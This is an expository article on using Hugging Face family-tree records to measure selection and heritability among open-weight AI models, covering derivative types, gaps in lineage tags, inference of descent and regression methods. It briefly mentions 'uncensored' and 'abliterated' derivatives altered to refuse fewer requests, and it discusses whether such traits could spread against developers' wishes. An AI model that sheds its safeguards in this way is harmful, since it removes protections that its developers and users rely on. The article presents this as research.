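# Measuring selection among AI models from the family trees of open-weight models

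## Open-weight models and the idea of selection among them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. People often alter these models and publish the results as new models, which others alter in turn. Model hubs, the websites that host these models, often record which earlier model each one came from. These records form family trees, some of them very large. By autumn 2026, the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 170,000 recorded derivatives, according to the news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

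Biologists use family trees and measurements of parents and offspring to learn whether a population is under selection, meaning that some traits are becoming more common because their carriers leave more descendants. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) proposed studying AI models in a similar way and collected records of 1.86 million models. How much researchers can learn this way depends on what the model files and records contain.

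### Weights and their publication

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start as random numbers. During training, a procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The result is a file of numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has about 28 billion weights by the count in Hugging Face's *Models*, the public listing of the largest hub. At the usual two bytes per number, they take up 56 gigabytes. The code that runs a model is short by comparison, and many models share it. Nearly all the differences between models of the same design are in the weights, including how well a model handles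 Portuguese and how readily it refuses requests.

A company that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model. Users send text to the company's computers and receive text back, but they can't see the weights, the code or the training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a copy of the weights and can run the model offline, test it, change it and pass it on. The licence may forbid some of this, but the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

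Developers who publish a model's weights often leave out other information about it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for a description of the training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description the Initiative asks for. Researchers studying inheritance among models can therefore inspect a model's weights in full, but will often have to guess which data shaped them.

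### What a model hub records

Hugging Face has been the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the platform's download history. A copy of the hub's listing from late October 2026 contains 3,192,960 models, and the company's autumn review, published at the end of November, also gives a figure above three million. The count rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026). The snapshot that Laufer and colleagues took in 2025, the largest of its kind at the time, contains fewer than 60% as many models as the hub does now.

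Each model has a page and a structured record that anyone can request through the hub's programming interface. According to Laufer and colleagues, the record includes the model's identifier (the uploader's account name followed by the model's name), the date and time of its creation, its task, such as text generation or image classification, and the software library that supports it. It also includes the number of likes, the number of downloads, which Hugging Face counts by its own rules, and a score that the site uses to rank models attracting attention.

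The remaining field is a list of tags, which contains most of the information needed to study descent. One tag gives the licence and others give the languages. A tag that begins with "base_model:finetune:" gives the identifier of the parent model from which the uploader made this one. The uploader, or the software they used, declares this link, so it is not based on comparing the two models' weights.

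Uploaders can add a model card, a free-text document on how they made the model, what it is for, how well it performs and what risks it carries. About 67 percent of the models in the 2025 snapshot had one. The median card had about 238 words and the longest had more than 18 million characters, so the cards are much harder to compare than the tags. Hugging Face began to log creation times on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date, so the dates don't show the order of events in the earliest families.

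### Four kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model made from another model, called its parent. The four common ways to make one differ in how much of the parent they preserve.

A developer makes a fine-tune by training the parent model further, starting from its weights instead of random numbers and using new data, usually far less than the parent needed. The October 2026 listing includes a model named Qwen3.5-4B-3D-Coder, which suggests a small Qwen model with extra training in writing code for three-dimensional graphics. A fine-tune keeps its parent's design and usually most of what the parent had learned, because the new training changes the weights only slightly. But any weight may change, and small changes can be enough to alter a conspicuous habit. Four of the thirty models at the top of the trending list that month had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, which uploaders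 use for versions altered to refuse fewer requests.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation, the developer takes a large table of weights *W* and trains two thin tables *B* and *A* whose product has the same shape as *W*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 numbers together, less than one percent as many. An illustrator might train an adapter on a few dozen drawings so that the image generator FLUX.1-dev draws in the illustrator's style. FLUX.1-dev had more children than any other model in the 2025 snapshot. A derivative made this way still contains the whole parent, so removing the adapter restores the original model, and the adapter does nothing without the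 parent.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models with no further training. The simplest method is to average them. Suppose one copy of a base model has been fine-tuned on mathematics and another on conversation, and a particular weight is 0.26 in the first and 0.18 in the second. In the merged model it is 0.22, and the developer hopes the result will be able to do both mathematics and conversation. Merging works best when the parents share a design and a recent ancestor, because otherwise weights at the same position in the two files may serve different functions. A merge inherits from each parent, and Laufer and colleagues liken it to sexual reproduction. They find it considerably rarer than the other ways of making a derivative. Merges also mean that the models' ancestry no longer forms a strict tree, because a model with two parents joins two branches.

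A quantization is a copy of a model at lower numerical precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen. To make a 4-bit copy, the conversion program divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest of the sixteen levels. This shrinks Qwen3.8-27B from 56 gigabytes to about 14, which a good home computer can hold. The copy behaves much like its parent, with small errors from the rounding, and contains nothing new. A great many users want such copies. In October 2026 the trending list showed a text model called flint with about 14,000 downloads. A few lines below was flint-GGUF, whose name suggests a conversion of flint to a file format popular for running models at home. It had about 178,000 downloads, though the original had more than three times as many likes.

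The conversion came from Unsloth, an account that specialises in such copies. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, ranks Unsloth third among all sources of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. Laufer and colleagues left quantizations and adapters out of their analysis of family resemblance, on the ground that these seldom have derivatives of their own. Unsloth's rank is in slight tension with this, but they can both be true, since Unsloth also publishes builds prepared for fine-tuning, and a few copies can have many derivatives while most have none. Still, repackaged copies do sometimes have derivatives.

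### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the American evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions. Arthur (2026) quotes them in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* and notes that they are generally accepted as a reasonable summary, though critics dispute how they deal with change by chance. The individuals in a population must differ (variation). Individuals of different types must have "different rates of survival and reproduction" in a given environment (differential fitness, in Lewontin's terms). Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). These conditions are not specific to genes, so they could hold for anything that copies itself or that people copy, such as model files.

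A small calculation shows how the conditions work together. Let *p* be the share of a population that carries some trait, and let carriers leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one that the others leave. If offspring always inherit the trait, its share changes in one generation by

Δ*p* = *sp*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *sp*).

Suppose that a fifth of all models have a permissive licence and that these leave 10 percent more derivatives than the rest. Then *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, and the share rises from 20 percent to about 21.6 percent in one generation and to about 39 percent after ten. The formula gives no change if there is no variation (*p* equal to 0 or 1) or no difference in reproduction (*s* = 0). It also assumes that offspring always inherit the trait. Arthur uses finches to show why inheritance matters. If long-beaked birds do better but do not reliably pass on long beaks, their share of the population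 fluctuates and never becomes high.

A hub records something relevant to each condition. Variation appears in the tags. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 different licences. More than three quarters of the models that list any language include English, but many models still differ in language and task. Researchers can add traits that no tag contains by downloading the models and testing them, for instance by counting how many of a set of requests each one refuses.

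A model's reproduction can be measured by counting its children, the models that name it as their parent. These counts can be uneven, as in one family in the 2025 snapshot that descends from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Sixteen of these had no children. The other two, both fine-tunes, produced all the later generations, and one left many more offspring than the other. Survival has a less obvious counterpart, because a model file does not age and an unpopular one can stay on the hub for years. A model stops competing mainly when people stop using it and building on it.

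To measure inheritance, a researcher follows a parent link and compares the two models' records. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different licences in 15 percent of some 320,000 links, so most children carry their parent's licence. But Lewontin required that reproductive success itself be inherited, meaning that the children of prolific models should tend to be prolific too. A licence could pass faithfully down a lineage without affecting how many derivatives each model leaves. Researchers can also use the parent links to test whether reproductive success is inherited, at least in families that include grandchildren.

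Interest in such tests comes partly from an argument about risk. Some authors hold that competition will favour whatever traits help AI systems to spread, whether or not people want those traits. Others doubt that evolution is the right description of a process in which people do the choosing. The argument relies heavily on theory and on analogy with living things. Evidence about actual AI systems is scarce, in part because the companies with the most capable models do not publish how one version descends from another. Even for open models, Laufer and colleagues found little earlier work on how models descend from one another across the whole community. The hub's records could be used to measure at least some steps of the argument. If models that refuse fewer requests leave more descendants, and those descendants also refuse less, then the trait can spread against the wishes of the developers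 who trained the original models to refuse. If either condition is not met, selection will not spread the trait on this hub.

### A natural laboratory and an experiment

A natural laboratory is a place where scientists can observe useful variation that they did not arrange. The Galápagos Islands are the classic case, where related finches live on separate islands under different conditions. A model hub is also a natural laboratory, because thousands of people have altered the same base models in different ways and the hub stores dated records of the results.

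In an experiment, the researcher assigns the trait at random and keeps the surroundings the same for all the subjects. Nobody does either on a hub. Qwen's success illustrates the problem of lacking random assignment. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's summer report, lists three reasons that the report gives for Qwen's lead in derivatives: steady releases, a wide range of model sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The same models have all three advantages, and they also perform well and carry a large company's name, so the derivative count cannot show how much of the lead is due to the licence. To measure the licence's effect, a developer could train a few hundred models, toss a coin for each to decide between a permissive and a restrictive licence, publish them all in the same way and count the derivatives a year later. The coin tosses would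 make the two groups alike on average in everything except the licence, including things that nobody thought to record.

No one has a few hundred good models to use for this. Researchers can instead compare models that are similar in size, age, developer and quality but differ in licence. This is worth doing and removes some of the confounding, but only from features that researchers can measure.

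The environment also changes over time. A model released in January 2026 had different competitors from one released in September and, to some extent, different kinds of uploader. 凤凰网 reported that in September, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the hub's new repositories, the folders that hold models, datasets and small applications. A trait that seems to become more common over such a period may have done so because the audience changed.

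A model hub is in some respects a better place to study selection than an island. A biologist rarely has a complete pedigree and can almost never revive an ancestor, whereas anyone can download a model from 2022 and test it beside its descendants. Researchers can also run experiments on part of the process. Using only computers, they can fine-tune fifty copies of one parent on randomly assigned data and measure which traits are passed on. Reproductive success is harder to test this way, because it depends on which models thousands of strangers decide to build on and whether they publish the results. According to The AI Wire, the summer report warned that activity on the hub does not measure private deployments. For example, if a company fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own staff and never uploads the result, that descendant will be missing from the family tree.

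## What counts as a parent, a descendant and a generation

A researcher needs a rule for deciding which model is the parent before counting a model's descendants or comparing a model with its parent. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) define a fine-tune's parent as the model whose weights the developer started training from. A base model has no parent, every other model in its tree has exactly one, and any model can have any number of children. The same rule works for adapters and quantizations, which also start from a single existing model. A merge starts from several, so Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) give it a set of parents in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*.

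A model's descendants are its children, their children and so on. Its generation is the number of links between it and its base model, which is generation zero. For example, Alibaba published Qwen2.5-7B and then a fine-tune of it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user named bartowski then quantized the fine-tune. The three models form a lineage, with the fine-tune in the first generation and the quantization in the second.

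A generation of models is one recorded step from parent to descendant, however much or little happened in it. If a company trains a model in ten private rounds and uploads only the last result, that counts as one generation. A hobbyist can create ten generations by uploading ten saved copies from a single training run, each naming the previous one as its parent. The usual formulas for measuring selection give a trait's change per generation, so the same rate could represent a year of work by many people in one family and an afternoon of uploads by one person in another.

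### The shape of the recorded trees

Laufer and colleagues took every link in their dataset of 1.86 million models from uploaders' tags. The hub limits each list of models to 1,000 entries, so they went through the lists page by page and then requested each model card separately. For their analysis of families, they kept only the 191,072 fine-tuning links. Each fine-tune in this set has one parent, so there are also 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent. Of these fine-tunes, 40,922 (21 percent) also had a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6 percent) had a recorded great-grandparent.

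The trees are mostly broad and shallow. Laufer and colleagues measured their shape by structural virality, which is the average number of links between two members of a tree. If all 146 derivatives in IBM's Granite family were children of the base model, the value would be just under 2. If they formed a single line of descent, it would be about 49. Many trees in the dataset have low values, which is consistent with a popular base model having many children and few grandchildren. Some families branch further down, as Granite does over five generations, and a few lineages are nearly 40 generations long. A lineage that long could come from dozens of developers building on one another's work or from one account uploading successive versions. Only the first would reflect many separate decisions to build on a model, and the two cannot be distinguished by depth alone.

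Depth also varies by field. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 314,000 models and found that over 96 percent of the computer-vision models were one link from the base, compared with 55 percent of the language models. Over 5 percent of the language models were at least five links away. Any study that needs several generations will therefore mostly cover language models.

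A newer snapshot has much the same shape. On 3 February 2026, Wei and colleagues collected records of 2,556,240 models and found usable parent links for 750,495. After cleaning, their network had 685,139 models, including 61,386 base models. Only 29,286 models had both a parent and a child, so fewer than one in twenty derivatives had recorded derivatives of their own. Still, *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 7 percent of model downloads go to models at least two derivations from their base.

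Counts of links are less consistent than counts of models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports about 3.02 million links in the dataset of Laufer and colleagues, while Wei and colleagues found 682,785 in a later, larger snapshot. Fewer than a third of models name any parent, so the higher figure would mean that those models have more than five parents each on average. That figure probably counts many links more than once, perhaps partly because the hub's tags often name the same parent twice, once with the type of derivation and once without.

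### Gaps and errors in the record

Uploaders can enter one identifier in the field for a model's parent, or several for a merge, according to *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's guide for uploaders. Hugging Face then infers the type of derivation unless the uploader has stated it. The field is optional, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that no mechanism exists to verify what people enter.

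Most uploaders leave the parent tag empty. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found one on 29.6 percent of 1.92 million models, and the share with usable links in the snapshot of Wei and colleagues is almost the same. Some of the untagged models are base models, which have no parent, so the share missing a parent is below 70 percent, but nobody knows how far below. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), both producers and users of models named undocumented base models as one of the most critical barriers to tracing lineage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that the type of derivation was also missing for more than half of models.

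The 2024 study by Horwitz and colleagues also examined the text of model cards. Of more than 800,000 models, about 36 percent had no card. The researchers had a language model read the remaining cards, and about 35 percent of those had no useful information about the model's origins. In total, about 60 percent of all models lacked this information. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. Many named only the base model.

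This last error changes the shape of the tree. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model to make A, and someone else fine-tunes A to make B but names the base model as B's parent. The base model then gains an extra child, A appears childless, and B is recorded one generation too early. If many uploaders do this, the recorded trees will be broader and shallower than the real ones, and base models will appear to have more children than they do. This may explain some of the breadth in Laufer and colleagues' data.

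The text of a model's card can sometimes identify its parent when the tags don't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derivatives with known base models. A simple program ignored the tags and listed the model names in each card's text in order of appearance. The right base model was on the list in 54.3 percent of cases, and when it was, it almost always came first. But all of these models had documented origins. The program would probably do worse on models without a parent tag, whose cards tend to be less detailed.

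Deleted models also leave gaps in the family tree. In the atlas study, Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models listed as sources for other models, of which 1,612 no longer existed on the hub. One deleted copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 3,038 links pointing to it. The researchers restored it to their graph by hand. Without this repair, its children would have had no parent in the data, and a careless analyst could have counted them as thousands of new base models.

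Upload dates offer a partial check for false links. In 99.73 percent of more than 400,000 documented parent-child pairs, the parent was uploaded before the child. In the remaining thousand or so, the link may be wrong, or the developer may have uploaded the parent late. The check cannot detect when an uploader lists a grandparent as the parent, because the grandparent is also older than the child.

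Laufer and colleagues note another limitation: different sizes of one release appear as separate base models. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, for example, are in different families. This is correct under the starting-weights rule if the developer trained each size from random weights. But the two models share a developer, a release and probably much of their training data, so counting them as independent cases overstates the amount of evidence.

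### Inferring descent from weights

Where tags are missing, a model's parent may be recoverable from its weights. Horwitz and colleagues' method, MoTHer, relies on a fine-tune's weights being close to its parent's and has four steps.

1. Compute a distance between each pair of models. For full fine-tunes, this is the Euclidean distance between their weights in each layer, averaged over the layers. For models made with low-rank adapters, the method uses the rank of the difference between the weights, because an adapter of rank 16 can change a layer only by a matrix of rank 16 or less.
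2. Group models that lie close together. Each group becomes one tree.
3. Estimate the direction of each possible link. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so this step needs another measure. The method uses kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are far from the average. For weights *w* with mean *μ*, it is E[(*w* − *μ*)⁴] / (E[(*w* − *μ*)²])², added up over the layers. The researchers found that this value rises during general pre-training and falls during fine-tuning, so the parent of a fine-tune should have the higher value.
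4. Add a penalty to links that run in the wrong direction, and find the tree that connects all the models in the group at the lowest total cost.

To test the method, the researchers trained several collections of 105 image classifiers, each with five trees of 21 models. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right two models in the right direction. Accuracy was 100 percent for adapters of varying rank, 94 percent for full fine-tunes and 83 percent for a mixture of adapters and fine-tunes. On a deeper tree of 121 models it was 79 percent.

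The conditions were favourable because every ancestor was present, every derivative had one parent, and the researchers supplied the number of trees and each model's stage of training. When the atlas study tested MoTHer on three real families from the hub, accuracy was 33 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 19 percent for Llama-3.2-1B and 51 percent for Stable Diffusion 2. On the Llama family, attaching every model to the parent with the most children was more accurate, at 25 percent.

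Horwitz and colleagues' next method, written for real repositories, scored 79, 80 and 85 percent on the same families. It finds the direction of a link from upload dates instead of kurtosis. Where possible, it takes the parents of merges from their model cards, since popular merging software lists them there. It also separates two patterns that can't be distinguished by weight distance alone. Saved copies from one training run should form a chain, and a batch of experiments on the same parent should form a fan of siblings. The method builds a chain if the models with the most similar weights are also closest in upload time.

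The method also assumes that quantizations have no children, because that was true of 99.41 percent of the documented ones. Without this rule, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80 to 37 percent. The rule is reasonable for rebuilding a tree, but a tree rebuilt this way cannot show whether quantizations leave descendants. The test used documented links as the correct answers, so accuracy on undocumented models could be lower.

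Newer work continues on the direction problem. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a test set of 16 language-model families with 160 descendants. Each family consists of a base model and its children, so results on this set will not show how well a method handles grandchildren.

### Inferring descent from fine-tuning paths

In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues published a method that finds parents without access to the weights. It uses the probabilities that a model gives to known answers, which some commercial services return. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probabilities that the model gives to the answers in the training examples, and a child should keep most of its parent's gain. The method therefore looks for pairs of models in which the second is better than the first on exactly one task and no worse on the others.

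For a possible parent *f* and child *m*, let δ be the change in the average log-probability of the answers to one task. The score is

*s*(*f* → *m*) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes over all tasks and δ_min is the lowest. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths problems to make A, with a gain of 0.5, and then fine-tunes A on summaries to make B, with a gain of 0.3. From A to B only summaries improve, so the score is 0.3. From the base model to B both tasks improve, so the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. From B to A summaries get worse, so the score is −0.3. The method chooses the tree with the highest total, which is base → A → B with 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Making both models children of the base would give only 0.7.

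If the gain on maths in the example had been 0.7, the score from the base model to B would be 0.4, and the method would wrongly make B a child of the base. This error occurs whenever the earlier gain is more than twice the later one. It is a realistic problem, since Ogawa and colleagues report a far larger gain on maths problems than on their other tasks.

They tested the method on 25 small trees built from three base models, and most of the trees had seven models. It found the right parent 74 percent of the time when they had the model's training examples. With other examples from the same sources, it was right 56 percent of the time, and as low as 23 percent for one configuration. Attaching every model to its base model would have scored 32 percent. People who want to trace a model on the hub seldom have its training examples, so the lower figures are more relevant.

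The method also requires a list of all the tasks in the tree and, in its main form, knowledge of which model is the base. It does not handle merges. Its hardest assumption to meet is that no intermediate model is missing. If A is absent from the set in the example, the method has to make the base model B's parent, because no other candidate is left. MoTHer has the same limitation, because it also connects only the models it receives. Real hubs have deleted and unpublished models, so both methods will sometimes record grandchildren as children. Missing tags distort the trees in the same direction as missing models, so adding inferred links to the recorded ones will not necessarily correct the distortion.

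### Inferring relatedness from answers

Some methods need only the text that a model produces. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics. It treats a prompt as a gene and the token that follows (a word or piece of a word) as an allele, one version of that gene. A model resembles a population because it produces different tokens at different frequencies. The method runs each model 32 times on each of 128 prompts and compares the token frequencies across models.

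Suppose that after one prompt, the first model gives "the" 80 percent of the time and "a" 20 percent, while the second gives them 60 and 40 percent. The similarity is

*S* = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / √[(0.8² + 0.2²)(0.6² + 0.4²)] ≈ 0.94,

and the genetic distance is −log *S*, or about 0.06. With many prompts, the method adds up each of the three sums over all of them before dividing. A standard algorithm from biology, neighbour joining, then turns the table of distances into a tree.

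The tree had the correct structure for five models from the Mistral family whose history is known. In a larger test with 111 open and 45 closed models, most models grouped with their own families. But the algorithm comes from a field in which ancestors are usually extinct, so it puts every model at the tip of a branch, even one like Mistral 7B that is the parent of others in the set. The tree therefore shows which models are similar, but not which came first.

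Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare the meaning of whole answers. They give each model 600 prompts, use another model to convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compress these lists into a single short one for each model. They tested the method on 83 pairs of models linked on the hub and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated, all drawn from 305 models. The method classified 92 to 93 percent of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 74 percent for PhyloLM.

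That accuracy would not carry over to a search of the whole hub. The 305 models form 46,360 possible pairs, of which 83 have a recorded link. In the test, the method wrongly linked roughly one in ten unrelated pairs. At that rate, it would produce more than 4,000 false links, along with about 80 of the 83 recorded ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that some apparent errors are real relationships that nobody recorded, which is plausible, but the method is still better suited to narrowing down a few candidates. For example, the card for Vicuna, a well-known chatbot, describes it as a fine-tune of Llama without naming the version, and the method placed it close to the original Llama models.

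Distance between answers is also a poor way to count generations. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model, ten examples moved it 0.69 units from its starting point, and 10,000 moved it only 0.80. A model fine-tuned on few examples could therefore look almost as distant from its parent as one fine-tuned on many.

### Merges, teachers, copies and look-alikes

The starting-weights rule works well for most fine-tunes, but merges require further choices. If someone merges a first-generation model with a sixth-generation one, the result could be in generation two or seven. Laufer and colleagues used only the first-listed parent when they measured the depth of their trees, so a merge's generation in their data depends on the order in which the uploader listed its parents. Reporting both the shortest and the longest route to a base model would avoid this.

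Merges also join families that have no common ancestor. The network of Wei and colleagues has 61,386 base models, and each would be the root of a separate tree if no model had more than one parent. The network has only 29,362 separate groups. The largest contains 43.7 percent of all the linked models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which come from three different companies. Membership of the same group is therefore weak evidence that two models are related. Some links recorded as merges do not involve averaging weights. For example, Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B appears as a merge of models that include an image model from Google and a language model from Alibaba. Those two models have designs too different for their weights to be averaged, so Eagle2.5-8B has to contain them as separate parts.

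Weights can sometimes reveal the parents of a merge. In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged three image models in pairs and fine-tuned the results. They correctly identified both parents every time, though from only three candidates. The descendants of one pair had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent and 0.19 to the other, even though each parent had supplied half of the average.

Another hard case is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. DeepSeek made several small models by fine-tuning Qwen models on text from its own R1 model. By the starting-weights rule, Qwen is the parent and R1 is not an ancestor, although R1 is the source of the behaviour that DeepSeek wanted to pass on. If the new model had started from random weights, it would count as a base model with no ancestors. The hub has no category for teachers,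 so a study of selection should record them separately where possible. Otherwise, a trait that came from a teacher may look like a new mutation in the family.

It is unclear whether an exact re-upload should count as a child, because all of its weights come from another model and nobody has changed them. In a study of how traits change between parent and child, it makes sense to treat the copies as one model, since a copy always matches its original. In a study of which models spread, the copying itself may be of interest. In the atlas study, Horwitz and colleagues kept one of the identical models and assumed that the others had no children. This improved accuracy on two of the three test families but reduced it from 89 to 85 percent on Stable Diffusion 2, perhaps because people had built on the copies in that family. Only the tag can show which copy a developer used, because the copies'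 weights are identical.

Finally, two models can behave alike without a common ancestor, which biologists call convergence. Yax and colleagues found that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models behaved similarly. Three different organisations had trained them, each on its own version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. These models are unrelated by the starting-weights rule, and researchers can confirm this by comparing weights where the designs match. Horwitz and colleagues sorted 105 image classifiers of the same design into their five families without error. Answers alone cannot distinguish convergence from inheritance, which limits their use in studying inheritance. If a researcher infers that two models are related because they behave alike, and then measures how alike related models behave, the result will be high whether or not anything was inherited.

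## Heritability: how far derivatives resemble their parents

Selection can spread a trait only if children tend to have it when their parents do. Heritability measures the strength of this tendency as the share of the differences among parents that reappears among their children, excluding the effects of surroundings that parents and children share. Suppose one model refuses 30 percentage points more of a set of test requests than another, and its children refuse 21 points more than the other model's children. If descent is the only reason for the children's difference, the heritability of refusal is 21/30, or 0.7.

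### Similarity and persistence

Heritability differs from similarity, which is how alike two models are, and from persistence, which is how often a trait passes from parent to child unchanged. A trait can persist in every lineage and still have no measurable heritability.

Heritability describes a trait in a particular population, so a figure from one model family may not apply to another. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, show this. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, ran the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through seven tokenizers in 31 languages. The Amharic text takes 8.3 times as many tokens as the English one with Mistral 7B's tokenizer, and 3.8 times as many with Qwen 2.5's. Fine-tunes usually keep their parent's tokenizer, because changing it means retraining the model's input layer. Among Qwen 2.5 models that keep it, the Amharic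 ratio is always 3.8. Every child matches its parent, but the parents do not differ from one another, so the heritability is undefined. If the sample also includes Mistral 7B models that keep their tokenizer, the children differ exactly as their parents do, and the heritability is 1.

Câmara argues that a fine-tune also takes its knowledge, cultural leanings and licence from its base. This argument relies on earlier research, and Câmara declares a conflict of interest as the founder of a company that develops language models. For licences, the argument is about legal obligations, such as the Llama 3.1 requirement that the name of any distributed derivative begin with "Llama". The licences that uploaders declare can differ from these obligations, and some derivatives have a different licence tag from their parent's.

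Some traits have no heritability because every model has them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* compared the names of the settings in models' configuration files and found 68 that appear in all models. Derivatives always share these names with their parents, but the names can't be used to identify which parent a model came from.

Exact copying is an extreme case. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) argues that a model that reproduces only by copying its weight file cannot evolve, because copying adds no variation. If several different models copied themselves this way, selection could still favour one of them, but it would end once the others had disappeared.

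Hintze also ran experiments with tiny language models, each of which writes the program that trains its own offspring. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and every altered one was broken. Hintze then used an ancestor whose program included comments, which the computer ignores. One offspring had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment and still worked, and all 20 of its children had the same change. This is better evidence of heritability than the exact copies, because it shows that a difference between two parents reappears in their offspring.

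### The parent–offspring regression

Biologists usually estimate heritability by plotting each child's trait against its parent's and fitting a straight line:

child = *a* + *b* × parent + error.

The slope is

*b* = Cov(parent, child) / Var(parent).

The variance measures how much the parents differ from one another, and the covariance measures how much the children vary with their parents.

Suppose that four models refuse 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of a set of test requests. Each has the same number of children, and their children average 18, 32, 46 and 60 percent, respectively. The parents' mean is 50, with deviations of −30, −10, 10 and 30. The children's mean is 39, with deviations of −21, −7, 7 and 21. The covariance, the average product of each parent's deviation and its children's, is 350. The parents' variance, the average of their squared deviations, is 500. The slope of the regression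 line is 350/500 = 0.7, and the line is child = 4 + 0.7 × parent.

The mean refusal rate fell from 50 to 39 percent without any selection, since every parent had the same number of children. The fall came from transmission bias, as fine-tuning lowered the rate by 2 points in the family that started at 20 percent and by 20 points in the one that started at 80. The slope does not show whether the mean changed, because it measures only how much of the difference between parents remains between their children.

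Similarity can't replace the slope either. In the example, children differ from their parents by 11 points on average. If every family had instead dropped by 11 points, to 9, 29, 49 and 69 percent, the average distance would be the same, but the slope would be 1. If every child had a refusal rate of 50 percent, the children's mean would equal their parents' mean, but the slope would be zero.

For a yes-or-no trait, the slope is the proportion of carriers' children that have the trait minus the proportion of non-carriers' children that have it. Suppose that 95 percent of the children of models with an English tag also have the tag, as do 90 percent of the children of other models. The slope is only 0.05, because nearly all uploaders add the tag whatever parent they start from. A high match rate can also overstate inheritance for licences, which match in 85 percent of the parent–child links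 that Laufer and colleagues examined. Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60 percent of the licences reported on the hub, so many unrelated models also match.

A merge has several parents, so the regression uses their weighted mean:

parental mean = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the parents' traits and the weights *w* add up to 1. If a developer makes a merge from 70 percent of a model that refuses 20 percent of requests and 30 percent of one that refuses 80 percent, the parental mean is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 percent. Using the mixing proportions as weights is an assumption, and the uneven resemblance that Horwitz and colleagues found after an equal merge casts doubt on it. A merged model may also refuse more than either parent does. It is therefore safer to analyse merges separately from fine-tunes. Biologists who have data on only one parent of an animal double the slope,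 since the other parent supplies half of the genes. A fine-tune has a single parent, so its slope needs no doubling.

Measuring the parents imprecisely lowers the slope. If the researcher in the example tested each parent on only ten requests, chance would raise the variance of the parents' measured rates from 500 to about 700. The expected slope would fall from 0.7 to about 0.5, even though inheritance had not changed. Testing models on many requests solves this problem. Wrong parent links can also lower the slope and are harder to fix.

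### Family resemblance in the hub's records

Laufer and colleagues measured how similar related models are, using the hub's structured records. They treated each record as a piece of text, counted its words and pairs of words, and gave more weight to rare terms. By their definition, a term found in one record in a thousand counts 500 times as much as a term found in half of them. Each record thus becomes a list of numbers *v*, and the similarity of two records is

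(*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (|*v*₁| |*v*₂|),

which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the records share no terms.

Fine-tunes from the same family were considerably more similar to each other than random pairs of models were. Similarity also decreased with the number of generations between two models, so models resembled their parents more than their grandparents. But siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent) were on average more similar to each other than to that parent.

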